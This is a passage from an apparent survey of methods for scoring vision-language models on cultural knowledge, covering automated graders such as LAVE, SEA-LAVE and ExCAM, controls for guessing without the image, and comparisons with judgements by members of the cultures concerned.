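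In a separate study of the Indian questions, five people sorted each answer into one of five categories: completely correct, correct but not culturally specific, correct but not precise, correct but neither culturally specific nor precise, or completely incorrect. The grader's scores were close to the share of completely correct answers alone, as expected from its strict prompt. People were more generous overall, but they rated most answers either completely correct or completely incorrect. A yes-or-no score may therefore lose less information for short answers like these than it does for captions.

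#### Answers without the image

A grader that compares text with text cannot tell whether a model used the image. Some questions give a good deal away. The one about the jebena mentions Ethiopian coffee, so a language model that knows about Ethiopian coffee could answer it without seeing the woman or the pot. Awal and colleagues measured how far such guessing goes by giving GPT-4 three kinds of input without the image:

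- the question alone
- the question and the country
- the question and the names of things that Google Lens, an image search tool, had found in the image

Adding the country or the Lens names to the question raised GPT-4's score. The Lens names helped most, but GPT-4 still scored far higher when it saw the image. Most of its success on the benchmark therefore depends on the image, although any single correct answer could still be a guess. The exception was Brazil, where the Lens names were enough for a very good score. The researchers suspect that many of the Brazilian questions require only a rough idea of what the image shows.

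The researchers had already abandoned one version of the benchmark for this reason. GPT-4 had written the questions for that version from image captions, object labels and background text, and it then scored above 90% on those for India, Germany and Poland. These questions turned out to need little visual detail or cultural knowledge, so the researchers replaced them with questions written by people.

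#### Scores from 2024

GPT-4o scored highest in 2024, averaging 61.4% across the 11 countries, followed by Gemini Pro Vision (53.0%), Claude 3.5 (51.7%) and InternVL 1.5 (46.2%). GPT-4o's scores ranged from 43% for Nigeria to 76% for Brazil. It answered more than 80% of questions about celebrations correctly, but only 57% to 59% of those about beliefs and customs. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so these scores are out of date.

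A score of 100% was not a realistic target, because people's own answers did not always match. Awal and colleagues used LAVE to score each person's answer against the others for 1,455 questions with at least three human answers. The average scores ranged from about 55% to 85% by country. For one Nigerian question, about the local name of an item that people in the image were beating, the answers were "Ìlù", "Igba" and "drums". The first is a Yoruba word and the second an Igbo word, so people who know the object well can still give different answers.

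### SEA-LAVE

Pranav and colleagues extended LAVE for Rice-VL, their benchmark for Southeast Asia. Their metric, SEA-LAVE, combines three marks:

$$\text{SEA-LAVE} = \frac{TU + CU + \frac{CI}{2}}{3}$$

*TU* (text understanding) records whether the answer means the same as the expected one. *CU* (cultural understanding) records whether the answer fits the relevant cultural practice or context, and *CI* (country identification) records whether it names the right country.

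The grader's prompts, which the researchers print in an appendix, allow three values for the country mark: 0 for a wrong country or none, 1 for another country in Southeast Asia and 2 for the correct one. Halving this mark puts it on the same scale as the other two, so a perfect answer scores 1. The main text of the paper describes all three marks as binary, but a perfect answer would then score only (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.833, and the results include three higher averages, two of them 0.87.

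The formula gives a third of the score to the country, even when the question does not ask for it. Applied to the Thaipusam photograph, the criteria could produce these scores:

| Answer | TU | CU | CI | SEA-LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaipusam, a Tamil Hindu festival in Malaysia | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Thaipusam, a Tamil Hindu festival, with no country | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |
| The wrong event, with some cultural detail and the right country | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
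| A colourful parade in Vietnam | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Carnival in Brazil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

The two answers that tie at 0.667 resemble the ones Claude 3 Opus and Qwen-VL 2.5 gave with the regional hint. Claude named the festival but no country, and Qwen described a dance but named a correct country, Indonesia. Whether the dance would earn the mark for cultural understanding depends on how the grader applies the criteria. The prompt for open questions rules out inaccurate detail, so a careful grader would give the dance 0, for a total of 0.333. The prompt for true-or-false questions is looser and lets the grader give the mark for "any relevant cultural detail".

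A more serious problem is that the prompt tells the grader to mark only the model's explanation, and none of the three marks depends on whether the model correctly chose "true" or "false". A model could choose the wrong answer and still score well by adding a sentence about local dress and naming the country.

#### What the grader sees

For an open question, the grader's prompt contains the question, the model's answer, and labels for the culture, the "sub-culture" (for example, a particular dish) and the country. It doesn't include the image or a reference answer. The sub-culture label can serve as the reference for a question such as "What dish is this?", but if the question is about how people prepare or eat the dish, the grader has to rely on what it learned in training.

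The grader is Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model that Pranav and colleagues chose over GPT-4 and Claude so that others could repeat the grading. It is also one of the six models that the benchmark tests. Leiter and colleagues warn that automated graders may give higher scores to models trained on data similar to their own. If that happened here, Qwen still came only fifth on average with the standard prompt. The greater concern is that a model with gaps in its knowledge of Southeast Asia is judging other models' statements about the region. Pranav and colleagues do not report comparing its grades with human ones, so the size of this problem is unknown.

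#### The regional hint

Each model answered the questions twice, once with the sentence "This is a global setting" in the prompt and once with "This is a Southeast Asian setting". Averaged over the 11 countries with equal weight, every model scored higher with the regional sentence:

| Model | Average, global prompt | Average, regional prompt | Countries with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.65 | 0.67 | 6 |
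| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (11B) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Ovis 2 (8B) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 3 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 (7B) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Ola (7B) | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0 |

Individual scores changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's score on Timor-Leste rose from 0.26 to 0.71. On Thailand, its score fell from 0.72 to 0.49, while Ola's rose from 0.59 to 0.87. Pranav and colleagues conclude that regional context improves cultural reasoning, but 14 of the 66 scores went down, and they don't explain GPT-4o's drop on Thailand.

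Part of the improvement may come from the formula. A model with the information that an image is from Southeast Asia can gain at least 0.167 by naming any country in the region, even if it recognises nothing in the picture. If it names the right country by chance, it gains 0.333. Ola's average gain of 0.27 lies between the two. Better recognition could also explain the gain. Separate results for the three marks would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only the combined scores.

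The hint also affects the comparison between models. The paper concludes that the two closed models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, consistently outperform the open ones. But with the regional prompt, Ola matched GPT-4o and beat Claude 3 Opus on average.

### Checklists for vague questions

SEA-LAVE applies the same three criteria to every open question, whereas a checklist can set different criteria for each one. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to grade answers to HAERAE-Vision, a set of 653 questions that people posted with images in Korean online communities. Many of the questions are vague, such as a photograph with the words "How do I remove this?" Only about 24% require specifically Korean knowledge, for example of the Seoul subway or a Korean television drama.

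The researchers started from answers that the community had found helpful. A language model, o4-mini, turned each one into a checklist of one to five criteria, and native Korean speakers corrected or removed unsuitable ones. GPT-5-Mini then marked each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and had to quote the response as evidence whenever it gave credit. If question *i* has *mᵢ* criteria and *rᵢⱼ* is the mark for criterion *j*, the score for that question is

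$$q_i = \frac{r_{i1} + r_{i2} + \dots + r_{im_i}}{m_i}$$

The overall score is the mean of these question scores, so each question counts equally, however long its checklist is.

In one question, a user asks about a worm-like creature in the sea off Jeju, a Korean island. The checklist requires the animal's exact Korean name and a clear statement that it is a snail, not a worm. An answer describing a sea snail with a worm-like shell would meet one of the two criteria and score 0.5. A content check for the name would give that answer 0, the same score as an answer identifying the animal as a worm.

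The best models in the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 48.5% and 48.0%. Choi and colleagues then rewrote the questions to include what users had left out, such as the name of a game or a description of the object. This raised scores by 8 to 22 points across six models, and GPT-5 reached 57.6%. Much of what looks like missing knowledge may therefore be difficulty working out what the user wants.

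Clearer questions also made cultural gaps easier to see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the remaining errors, and the share it attributed to missing Korean knowledge rose from 12.7% to 19.0%. In one case, models described orange bags beside a country road as safety markers or wasp traps. The bags were sandbags for snowy roads, which the researchers say any Korean driver would have known.

To check the grader, four people rated how appropriate GPT-5-Mini's marks were for 250 responses. Choi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the grader and the human assessments. But the raters were evaluating marks the grader had already given, which may have influenced their judgment. Three other automated graders gave similar marks, although this would also happen if all four made the same mistakes. Where people objected, the grader had often matched a keyword without checking its meaning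 or given credit for an incomplete explanation. A language model can therefore repeat the mistakes of a word list, even when instructed to look for evidence.

### Museum records in Pothen

Museum catalogues offer ready-made criteria because each record already divides an object's history into fields. *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 750 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. Nine VLMs had to give each object's title, culture, period, place of origin and creator from images alone. An automated grader compared each answer with the museum's record and description and marked it 1 or 0.

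The checks against human judgement are more thorough than those for the other graders. Two people independently marked a sample of 675 outputs, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 88.4% of fields, with a kappa of 0.77. Agreement was highest for culture (0.89) and lowest for title (0.63). Title agreement was low partly because models added visual descriptions to the museums' short titles, and the raters disagreed about whether the longer versions still matched.

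Jiang and colleagues then compared four language models with the final human marks and chose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had the highest kappa, 0.79. When the same model later graded the full benchmark, its kappa on the sample was 0.76, about the same as the kappa between the two human graders. It changed its mark on 4.6% of the fields between the two runs, although the researchers had used the setting that minimises random variation.

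#### One field at a time or the whole record

The models got between 36% and 50% of fields right on average, but they got all five fields right for only 2% to 8% of objects. Both results come from the same marks, but in an average, a correct culture can make up for a wrong creator. The Cultural Awareness Score requires a complete match, while SEA-LAVE uses an average.

Complete matches could also arise by luck. If *A_f* is the share of correct answers for field *f*, and success on one field had no connection with success on another, the expected share of complete matches would be the product of the five:

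$$P = \prod_{f=1}^{5} A_f$$

If correct answers in the five fields were independent, GPT-4.1-mini would get all five right for 0.367 × 0.603 × 0.589 × 0.508 × 0.364, or 2.4%, of objects. Its actual share was 7.6%, and every other model also did better than it would have if the fields were independent. Correct fields therefore tend to occur together, which suggests that the models know certain objects well.

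For most objects, however, the models get only some details right. When a model named the correct creator, it got at least one other field wrong 83.5% of the time. Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly attributed a compote (a footed dish) to the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, but gave its culture as European and its origin as France or Germany. This answer would pass a content check for the maker's name.

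#### Credit for saying "unknown"

When a museum record does not name a creator, the grader gives 1 for an answer such as "unknown" and 0 for a definite name. This rewards answers that express uncertainty, but it can also distort the average score.

In a control test, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini received the museum's name and the object's title but no image. Their scores for culture, period and origin fell by 13 to 32 points, so the images clearly helped, but their scores for creator rose. GPT-4.1-mini's creator score rose from 36.4% to 43.7% because, without the image, it gave no creator for about 97% of objects and was marked correct whenever the record also listed none. For the 423 objects with a named creator, its score fell from 15.6% to 1.2%. Jiang and colleagues report results separately for objects with and without a named creator. Without that breakdown, the model would seem to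 identify creators better when it cannot see the objects.

#### Reliable marks, unreliable rankings

A grader can agree well with people on individual fields and still rank models differently. People marked all five fields for 584 outputs. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the nine models by their share of complete matches, the human and automated rankings correlated at only 0.28.

Human and automated grading rank the models differently mainly because complete matches are rare. People found four among GPT-4.1-mini's 51 outputs, which put it first, while the automated grader found two, which put it seventh. The full benchmark has many more outputs per model, but the margins of error still overlap for most models, and the researchers advise against reading much into small differences in rank.

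### ExCAM

ExCAM, the metric for text-only models from Leiter and colleagues, looks for mistakes, whereas the other graders described so far look for something that a correct answer should contain. It needs only an instruction and a response, with no reference answer. It writes a report that marks each faulty passage, names the type of error, rates its severity and explains what is wrong. The score is the sum of the deductions for these errors, a method the researchers took from machine translation evaluation.

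To train the metric, Leiter and colleagues combined material from nine existing datasets, including quizzes about everyday life, descriptions of etiquette and international opinion surveys. They treated the verified answers as free of errors and created faulty versions in two ways. For about 12,200 texts, they used a wrong answer, usually one already in the source dataset. For another 8,300, a language model inserted errors, such as a false claim about a language's history, and labelled them as minor or major. About 18,800 texts remained free of errors. The researchers then trained two open models, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, to produce the reports.

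Three people checked 80 of the English texts with inserted errors. For 94% of these texts, all three agreed that the marked passage contained a genuine cultural error, but for only 61% did all three agree that the marking was entirely right.

The better version of ExCAM, built on Gemma 3, was right about 80% of the time when judging whether a text contained an error, compared with about 66% for Gemma 3 without the training and 50% for guessing. On a smaller set of 900 texts, ExCAM also did significantly better than GPT-5 on six of the nine datasets, although the threshold for significance was lenient.

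ExCAM's training carried over only partly to new material. When the researchers left each of the nine datasets out of the training in turn and tested on it, ExCAM significantly outperformed all the untrained models on four of them. On a dataset about recognising irony in different varieties of English, it did no better than chance.

The reliability of ExCAM's warnings depends on how many of the texts contain errors. ExCAM found an error in 72% of the faulty texts but also reported one in 13% of the correct texts. If only 100 of 1,000 texts contained a cultural error, ExCAM would flag 72 of them along with 117 correct texts at those rates, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. A person would still have to read the reports. The explanations in them are often useful, and people rated their similarity to the correct explanation 4.0 out of 5 on average. But when the mistake was a wrong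 quiz or survey answer and ExCAM detected it, only 48% of the explanations gave the right answer word for word.

The survey questions also build a doubtful assumption into the metric. They ask a model to answer as a typical person from a country, and only the most common answer counts as correct. In one example about Malaysia, the most common answer is "Not too well", so ExCAM's report marks "Not well at all" as an error, though many Malaysians may hold that view. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may favour majority opinions and advise users to account for this.

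ExCAM cannot replace a content check for VLMs because it evaluates only the text, not the image. When GPT-4o mistook the Thaipusam procession for Carnival, its answer correctly stated where people celebrate Carnival, so a text-only metric would have no basis for lowering the score.

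## Mentioning a cultural element without recognising it

Even a perfect grader can only determine whether an answer mentions the expected element. A mention doesn't by itself show that the model recognised the element in the image or understands what it is, though readers usually assume both.

To recognise an element here means to identify it from what the image shows. Suppose the image shows a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell. These invented answers show how recognition and mention can come apart:

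| | Answer mentions "nadaswaram" | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recognised it** | "A nadaswaram", from a model that also rejects "oboe" for the same photograph | "The long wooden pipe that musicians play at South Indian weddings" |
| **Model did not recognise it** | "A nadaswaram", a lucky guess because the question mentions a wind instrument at a Tamil wedding | "An oboe" |

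A check for the name scores both answers in the left column 1 and both in the right column 0. Let *r* be the share of items that a model recognises, *m* the chance that it mentions an element it has recognised, and *g* the chance that it mentions one it has not. The share of hits that reflect recognition is then

$$P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{hit}) = \frac{rm}{rm + (1-r)g}$$

where the denominator is the hit rate. If *r* is 0.4, *m* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.2, the hit rate is 48%, and three quarters of the hits reflect recognition. If *g* is only 0.02, the hit rate falls to 37%, but 97% of the hits reflect recognition. The second score is lower and much easier to interpret.

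### Guessing without the image

The simplest way to estimate *g* is to ask the same questions without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) did this with general questions not specifically about culture. Models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image but only 5% to 9% without it, so guessing can explain few of the correct answers.

Cultural questions can reveal more of the answer. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) tests whether VLMs can work out what people in different cultures think and feel. On the part drawn from CulturalVQA, an older model, Qwen-VL-Chat, scored 39.78% without images and 60.92% with them. Its successors Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL scored highly even without images, perhaps because they relied on the wording of the questions and on regularities in the dataset. On CulturalVQA itself,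 by contrast, most of GPT-4's success depended on the image.

Testing a model without the image only detects clues in the text, such as the regional sentence in Rice-VL's prompt. It cannot show whether the model recognised an instrument or inferred its name from the Tamil wedding in the same photograph.

### CROPE and similar-looking concepts

A model that recognises a nadaswaram should also answer "no" when asked whether it is a different instrument. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,060 yes-or-no questions. The questions cover concepts that native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese had suggested for earlier datasets, limited to those with Wikipedia pages in few languages. The thavil, a South Indian drum, has a page in 11 languages, for example, while "cat" has one in 267.

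For each image they also needed wrong concepts that resembled the right one in appearance or use, such as a tambourine for the thavil. They gathered candidates from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and from a language model. They then used PaliGemma, a VLM, to find the candidates most likely to cause mistakes. Three people who spoke the relevant language checked each question. The correct answer was "yes" for 35.3% of the questions.

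To compare these concepts with familiar ones, the researchers also ran POPE, an existing yes-or-no test about common objects. They reported the F1 score, which penalises both false acceptances and false rejections, and consistency, which gives credit for an image only if the model accepts the right concept and rejects the wrong ones.

| Model | F1 on common objects (POPE) | F1 on cultural concepts (CROPE) | Consistency on CROPE | "Yes" answers on CROPE |
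|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.5 | 79.3 | 50.2 | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 85.1 | 79.1 | 64.8 | 43.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 62.3 | 38.4 | 60.6% |
| Molmo | 83.9 | 62.5 | 43.5 | 66.7% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but Molmo's results still illustrate the problem well. Molmo answered "yes" almost twice as often as it should have, so it would score well on a test with questions only about concepts that were present. GPT-4o did equally well on both tests, which suggests that the questions were answerable and that the other models' difficulty was with the concepts.

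The researchers also tried adding a Wikipedia summary of the concept to the question. This made the open models answer "yes" more often and lowered their scores. When the wrong concept came from a different category, such as an animal in a question about a drink, the summary helped most models or did little harm. The models therefore struggled mainly to tell similar concepts apart. In a separate study, people who did not know the concepts made better use of the material, reaching an F1 of 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with an example image and 80.9 with both.

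Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, measure how often a model accepts a false description after accepting the true one. Their benchmark has 9,990 items from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each has an image, a true statement and two plausible false ones. For a photograph of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword for dances and a hunting knife. If *A₊* is the share of true statements that a model accepts, and *A_all* is the share of items on which it also rejects both false statements, the counterfactual hallucination rate is

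$$\text{CFHR} = \frac{A_+ - A_{all}}{A_+}$$

AIN, a model built for Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements when tested in Arabic dialects but had a CFHR of 0.79, so it got only about 20% of the items entirely right. Gemma 3 27B, tested in Modern Standard Arabic, accepted 93% of the true statements and had a CFHR of 0.30, so it got about 65% entirely right. A test without false statements would make the two models look almost equal, because they differ by only four points on the true ones.

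A model can also get a low CFHR by rejecting nearly every statement, true or false, so Mousi and colleagues advise reading the CFHR together with *A₊*. Some of the statements are also debatable. In a check of 15% of the items, annotators agreed only 77.5% of the time on whether the image supported a statement.

### BLEnD-Vis

A second way to test a hit is to see whether the same knowledge survives a change of format. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, adapted 313 question templates about everyday life in 16 regions, such as one about popular street food. Each fact appears in three multiple-choice forms:

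- **Original:** which snack is a popular street food in a given country?
- **Rephrased:** in which country is a given snack a popular street food?
- **Image:** in which country is "this street food", shown in a picture, popular?

Each form has 21,782 questions with four options each, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The 4,916 pictures came from an image generator. Averaged over 12 models, accuracy was 54.0% on the original form, 52.0% on the rephrased form and 69.8% on the image form. Models answered both the rephrased and the image question correctly for only 42.2% of items.

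Tan and colleagues describe this as weak consistency between language and vision, but GPT-4o's inconsistency was almost entirely in one direction. It answered 63.4% of items correctly in the rephrased form, 92.0% in the image form and 60.8% in both. When it could connect a dish's name with a country, it nearly always chose the right country from the picture too. On another 31% of items, it succeeded only with the picture.

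One explanation is that a picture of a dish prompts associations that its name does not. Another is that the rest of the picture reveals the country. The image generator's prompt included the region, so it may have added local architecture, tableware or people. In that case, a model could choose correctly without recognising the dish. Real photographs contain such clues too. On 100 facts, three models scored an average of 74.7% with generated images and 76.3% with photographs that people had selected. The similar scores support using generated images as a substitute for photographs, but they do not show which parts of the images the models used.

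### Confused Tourists

Researchers can test how much models depend on an object's surroundings by keeping the object and changing what is around it. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, did this with 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments, adding a flag, a landmark or both from another country. In one version, they pasted pictures into the corners, each at most a fifth of the original's width and height. In the other, an image generator placed the object in a new scene. The models had to name the object and its country of origin.

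The false clues came from either an "easy" or a "hard" pairing. In one set of hard pairs, the other country was the nearest one in the dataset. These are some of the results for that set, with a flag as the false clue:

| Model | Country correct, original image | With a pasted flag | With a flag in a generated scene | Wrong answers in the generated scenes that named the flag's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
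| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 31.3% | 19.4% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 34.1% | 24.2% | 85.6% |

The pasted flags are the cleaner test because a small flag in the corner leaves the object almost untouched, while an image generator can distort a garment or a dish. The researchers did, however, rate a sample of the generated pictures 4.49 out of 5 for realism. Pasting in a flag still halved GPT-4.1's accuracy. Pasted landmarks lowered average accuracy by at most 6.9 points, compared with up to 18.4 for pasted flags.

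With the pasted flag, GPT-4.1 still named 40.8% of the objects correctly, down from 57.2%, but it gave the right country for only 31.3%. In at least some cases, then, it must have named the object correctly but given the flag's country instead of the right one. Such an answer would pass a content check for the object's name and fail one for its country.

Irawan and colleagues found cases of this in Gemini's written reasoning. For one garment, Gemini identified the style as West or Central African, then answered the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. When GPT-5 gave a wrong answer that didn't match the flag, it was often India or China. A model that often guesses these countries will score hits on Indian and Chinese items it has not recognised.

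A flag in an ordinary photograph is often good evidence of an object's origin, and people use it too. The experiment deliberately makes the flag misleading, so the drops do not measure how often models go wrong in daily use. They do show that for many hits on the original images, the model had not firmly identified the object's origin, because if it had, it could have ignored the flag.

The scoring rule adds some uncertainty. Under the paper's formula, an answer is correct if it forms part of an accepted label, whereas the usual check is whether the answer contains the label. If the label were "adobo", the answer "chicken adobo" would fail. The rule probably affects names more than countries, and it applies equally to the original and altered images.

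### Missing knowledge and failed recognition

A model that fails to recognise a cultural element in an image may know nothing about it, or may know a good deal about it but fail to connect that knowledge with the image. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, distinguish these cases with CulturalBind, a set of 1,090 concepts and 3,216 images. They gave each model the name of a concept and asked for a short description, and separately showed it an image and asked for the name.

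GPT-5.2 described 90.5% of the concepts correctly but scored only 44.6% on naming them from images. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 82.8% and 43.1%. Increasing model size improved description much more than recognition. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the description score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than two.

A further test rules out the possibility that images simply distract the models. The researchers asked factual questions in three ways, and Qwen3-VL 8B scored 39.3% when given the concept's name, 39.7% when given the name and an image, and 24.3% when given an image and a phrase such as "this wind instrument" instead of the name. Accuracy fell only when the name was removed. So a wrong answer to a visual question about the nadaswaram's role at weddings may be weak evidence that the model doesn't know that role.

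Conversely, a model can name a concept correctly without being able to give even a basic definition of it. GPT-5.2 scored 18.8% on recognising concepts that it could not describe from their names, compared with 41.0% for those it could. Both figures are below its overall score of 44.6%, so the researchers probably averaged them differently.

#### Editing a model to give the right name

Nikandrou and colleagues then corrected recognition errors through knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a trained model or adds a memory to it, without fully retraining it. They took about 800 to 870 errors from each of three models and corrected them one at a time. This is an unusual test case because they could produce a hit on purpose and then examine what came with it.

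One method, GRACE, stores each correction and applies it only when a new input closely resembles the old one. With GRACE, Qwen3-VL 8B gave the right name for 100% of the images it had been corrected on. The score was 6.4% with a different image of the same concept and 2.0% with a rephrased question about the original image. On a benchmark that used only the original images and questions, the model would appear to have learned every concept.

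Another method, MEND, uses a second network to compute changes to the model. The edited model scored 93.1% on the edited images and 85.9% on different images of the same concepts, so it had learned more than a single picture. But it correctly answered only 13.8% of factual questions about those concepts. Across all methods and models, scores on such follow-up questions, with or without an image, ranged from 7% to 28%.

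Part of this shortfall arises because Qwen3-VL 8B often lacked the relevant facts, regardless of editing. It correctly answered only 39.3% of the factual questions even when the questions included the name. But learning the name did little to help it use the facts it had. In a sample of its answers to questions about images, editing corrected 35, turned 21 from right to wrong and left 366 unchanged.

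### From naming to understanding

Understanding can depend on a detail that a content check does not cover. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ceramic plate with four koi fish, presented as a gift in Japan. The gift could offend because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. A plate with three fish would be harmless. A check for "koi" would give a score of 1 to a correct description of either plate.

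The benchmark contains 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, and the images in each pair differ only in the culturally relevant detail. The model has to classify each image as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and a pair is scored as correct only if both classifications are right. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% right, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%.

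When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%, the highest of any model. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is a greater obstacle than perception. The models did fail on more than half of the pairs even with descriptions, but the doubled score suggests that perception matters a good deal too. The descriptions may also have drawn attention to the decisive detail, such as the number of fish. Most of the images came from an image generator or editor, and each label needed agreement from only two of three local annotators, so some labels may be open to dispute.

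A model could correctly call the gift inappropriate without knowing why the number matters. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) examines such reasons in text-only tests. It borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which records what happened, and thick description, which interprets what it meant. In the thin tests, a model only judges whether behaviour is acceptable, while in the thick tests it answers freely and explains its reasoning.

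They used four datasets, including a new one called SpecNorm, with 3,766 scenarios about groups within countries. Each scenario describes a person, gives a situation and asks whether some behaviour is acceptable. GPT-5 graded the explanations of ten models on one quality per dataset:

| Quality | What the explanation must do | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Include every essential part of the relevant norm | 0.40–0.55 |
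| Specificity | Give the norm of the particular group, not just the country | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Explain what a symbol means in the culture | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo report that models with 75% to 82% label accuracy often gave fluent but culturally inappropriate explanations. The low scores for coverage and specificity are consistent with this finding. A model may correctly label something as unacceptable but leave out the condition that makes it so, or describe a national custom instead of a minority's.

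Their broader claim, that label-only tests systematically overestimate cultural competence, is harder to support. Models usually scored higher on the thin tests when every answer counted equally. But a model that always answered "yes" would be right on about 65% of SpecNorm, so the weighting matters. When "acceptable" and "unacceptable" cases carried equal weight, models averaged 0.74 in the thick tests and 0.67 in the thin ones. Writing an explanation may have helped them choose the less common label.

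The paper also treats the four qualities as independent skills, but it measures each on a different dataset with a different prompt. Scores may be higher for connotation than for specificity because the connotation questions are easier. Scoring the same answers on all four qualities would settle this.

### The case for content checks

Names are still important. A user who learns that an instrument is a nadaswaram can look it up, buy one or ask a musician about it, which is much harder with only "a wooden wind instrument". The CulturalBind results suggest that the name helps the model too, since Qwen3-VL 8B answered far more factual questions when it had the name. A check for the name therefore tests something that many other answers depend on, although members of a culture may find the name misplaced in a particular answer.

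A miss can also be strong evidence that the model did not recognise the element, if the question asks for its name. In the earlier example, with *r* at 0.4, *m* at 0.9 and *g* at 0.2, 92% of misses come from items that the model did not recognise. If the prompt asks only for a caption, and *m* falls to 0.3 and *g* to 0.05, that share drops to 67% because the model more often recognises an element without naming it. The paraphrase in the table is a reasonable caption but an incomplete answer to "What is this instrument called?"

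Extra controls can make hits more informative as well. For the nadaswaram, they might look like this:

| Control | Procedure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Ask the same question without the photograph | The wording gives away the name |
| Swapped image | Show an oboe in the same wedding scene | The model takes the name from the surroundings |
| Near-miss concept | Ask whether the original photograph shows an oboe | The model accepts any similar instrument |
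| Rephrasing | Ask for the name in different words | The answer depends on one wording |

The results for GRACE show that a second photograph of a nadaswaram would add a useful fifth test. Swapping images can also test a single visual clue. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025) uses 77 images of fire, from cultural traditions to emergencies such as wildfires, to see whether models mistake a disaster for a celebration.

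The controls should affect the score differently. A model that gives the right name without the image may still have recognised the instrument when it saw it. We cannot tell from the item whether it did, so it is better to remove the item than to mark it wrong. But if the model accepts "oboe" for the original photograph, it has made a mistake about that photograph, which is a good reason to withhold credit.

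Requiring success on every control also lowers the scores of models that do recognise the element. A model that passed each of the four controls 95% of the time would pass all of them only 81% of the time if its errors were independent. Benchmark designers can report the plain hit rate beside the stricter score, so readers can see how many hits each control removes.

The test without an image also needs repeating as models improve. Mousi and colleagues removed questions that both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without seeing the picture. A newer model with more cultural knowledge may be able to guess the answers to some of the remaining questions.

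## How automated graders compare with members of the culture

An answer can name the right element and pass every control for guessing, yet still seem wrong to people from the culture, who may notice that the name is out of place or the details around it are false. Developers who rely on an automated grader assume that its scores are close to those that members of the culture would give. Several studies test that assumption, and their results vary a lot between cultures.

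### Illustrated stories from five African communities

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared automated graders with 19 people from five communities: Kikuyu and Luo (Kenya), Hausa (Nigeria), AmaXhosa (South Africa) and Xichangana (Mozambique). These "culture representatives" identified with their community, had lived in its region and spoke its language. They judged illustrated stories made by AI models, so the study concerns generated text and images rather than answers about photographs. The graders were VLMs because they had to assess both text and pictures.

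Each story has four frames, each with a short paragraph and a picture. The stories are about people managing diabetes in everyday life, for example by changing what they eat. GPT-4.1 invented 40 characters per community, with attributes such as province, religion and occupation, and researchers from the communities checked that they were plausible. Seven language models then wrote 199 stories, in Portuguese for Xichangana and in English for the other communities, and an image generator illustrated them.

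The representatives judged only stories about their own community. They highlighted words and boxed parts of the pictures that influenced their judgement, and labelled each marker as connected or not connected with their culture. They then scored the whole story from 0 to 100. They made 18,805 annotations, split almost equally between text and pictures, and labelled 86% of the text markers and 74% of the image markers as connected. Afterwards they explained their judgements in 15 group discussions of about two hours each.

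Ochieng and colleagues sorted the markers into five categories:

- **Referential:** names, foods, places, objects and institutions
- **Procedural:** how people carry out everyday activities, such as preparing food
- **Contextual:** whether an element suits the situation, timing and purpose
- **Socio-geographic:** local conditions, such as clinics, markets, homes and roads
- **Linguistic register:** dialect, tone, forms of address and switches between languages

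A content check mainly covers the first category. Many of the representatives' complaints fell into the others. From the discussions, the researchers identified eight ways in which the stories went wrong:

| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | An element from another community replaces a local one | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
| Hallucination | The story invents a practice or gives a real term a false meaning | Umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food |
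| Forced insertion | A plausible element has no real connection with the story | One Kikuyu name among details from other cultures |
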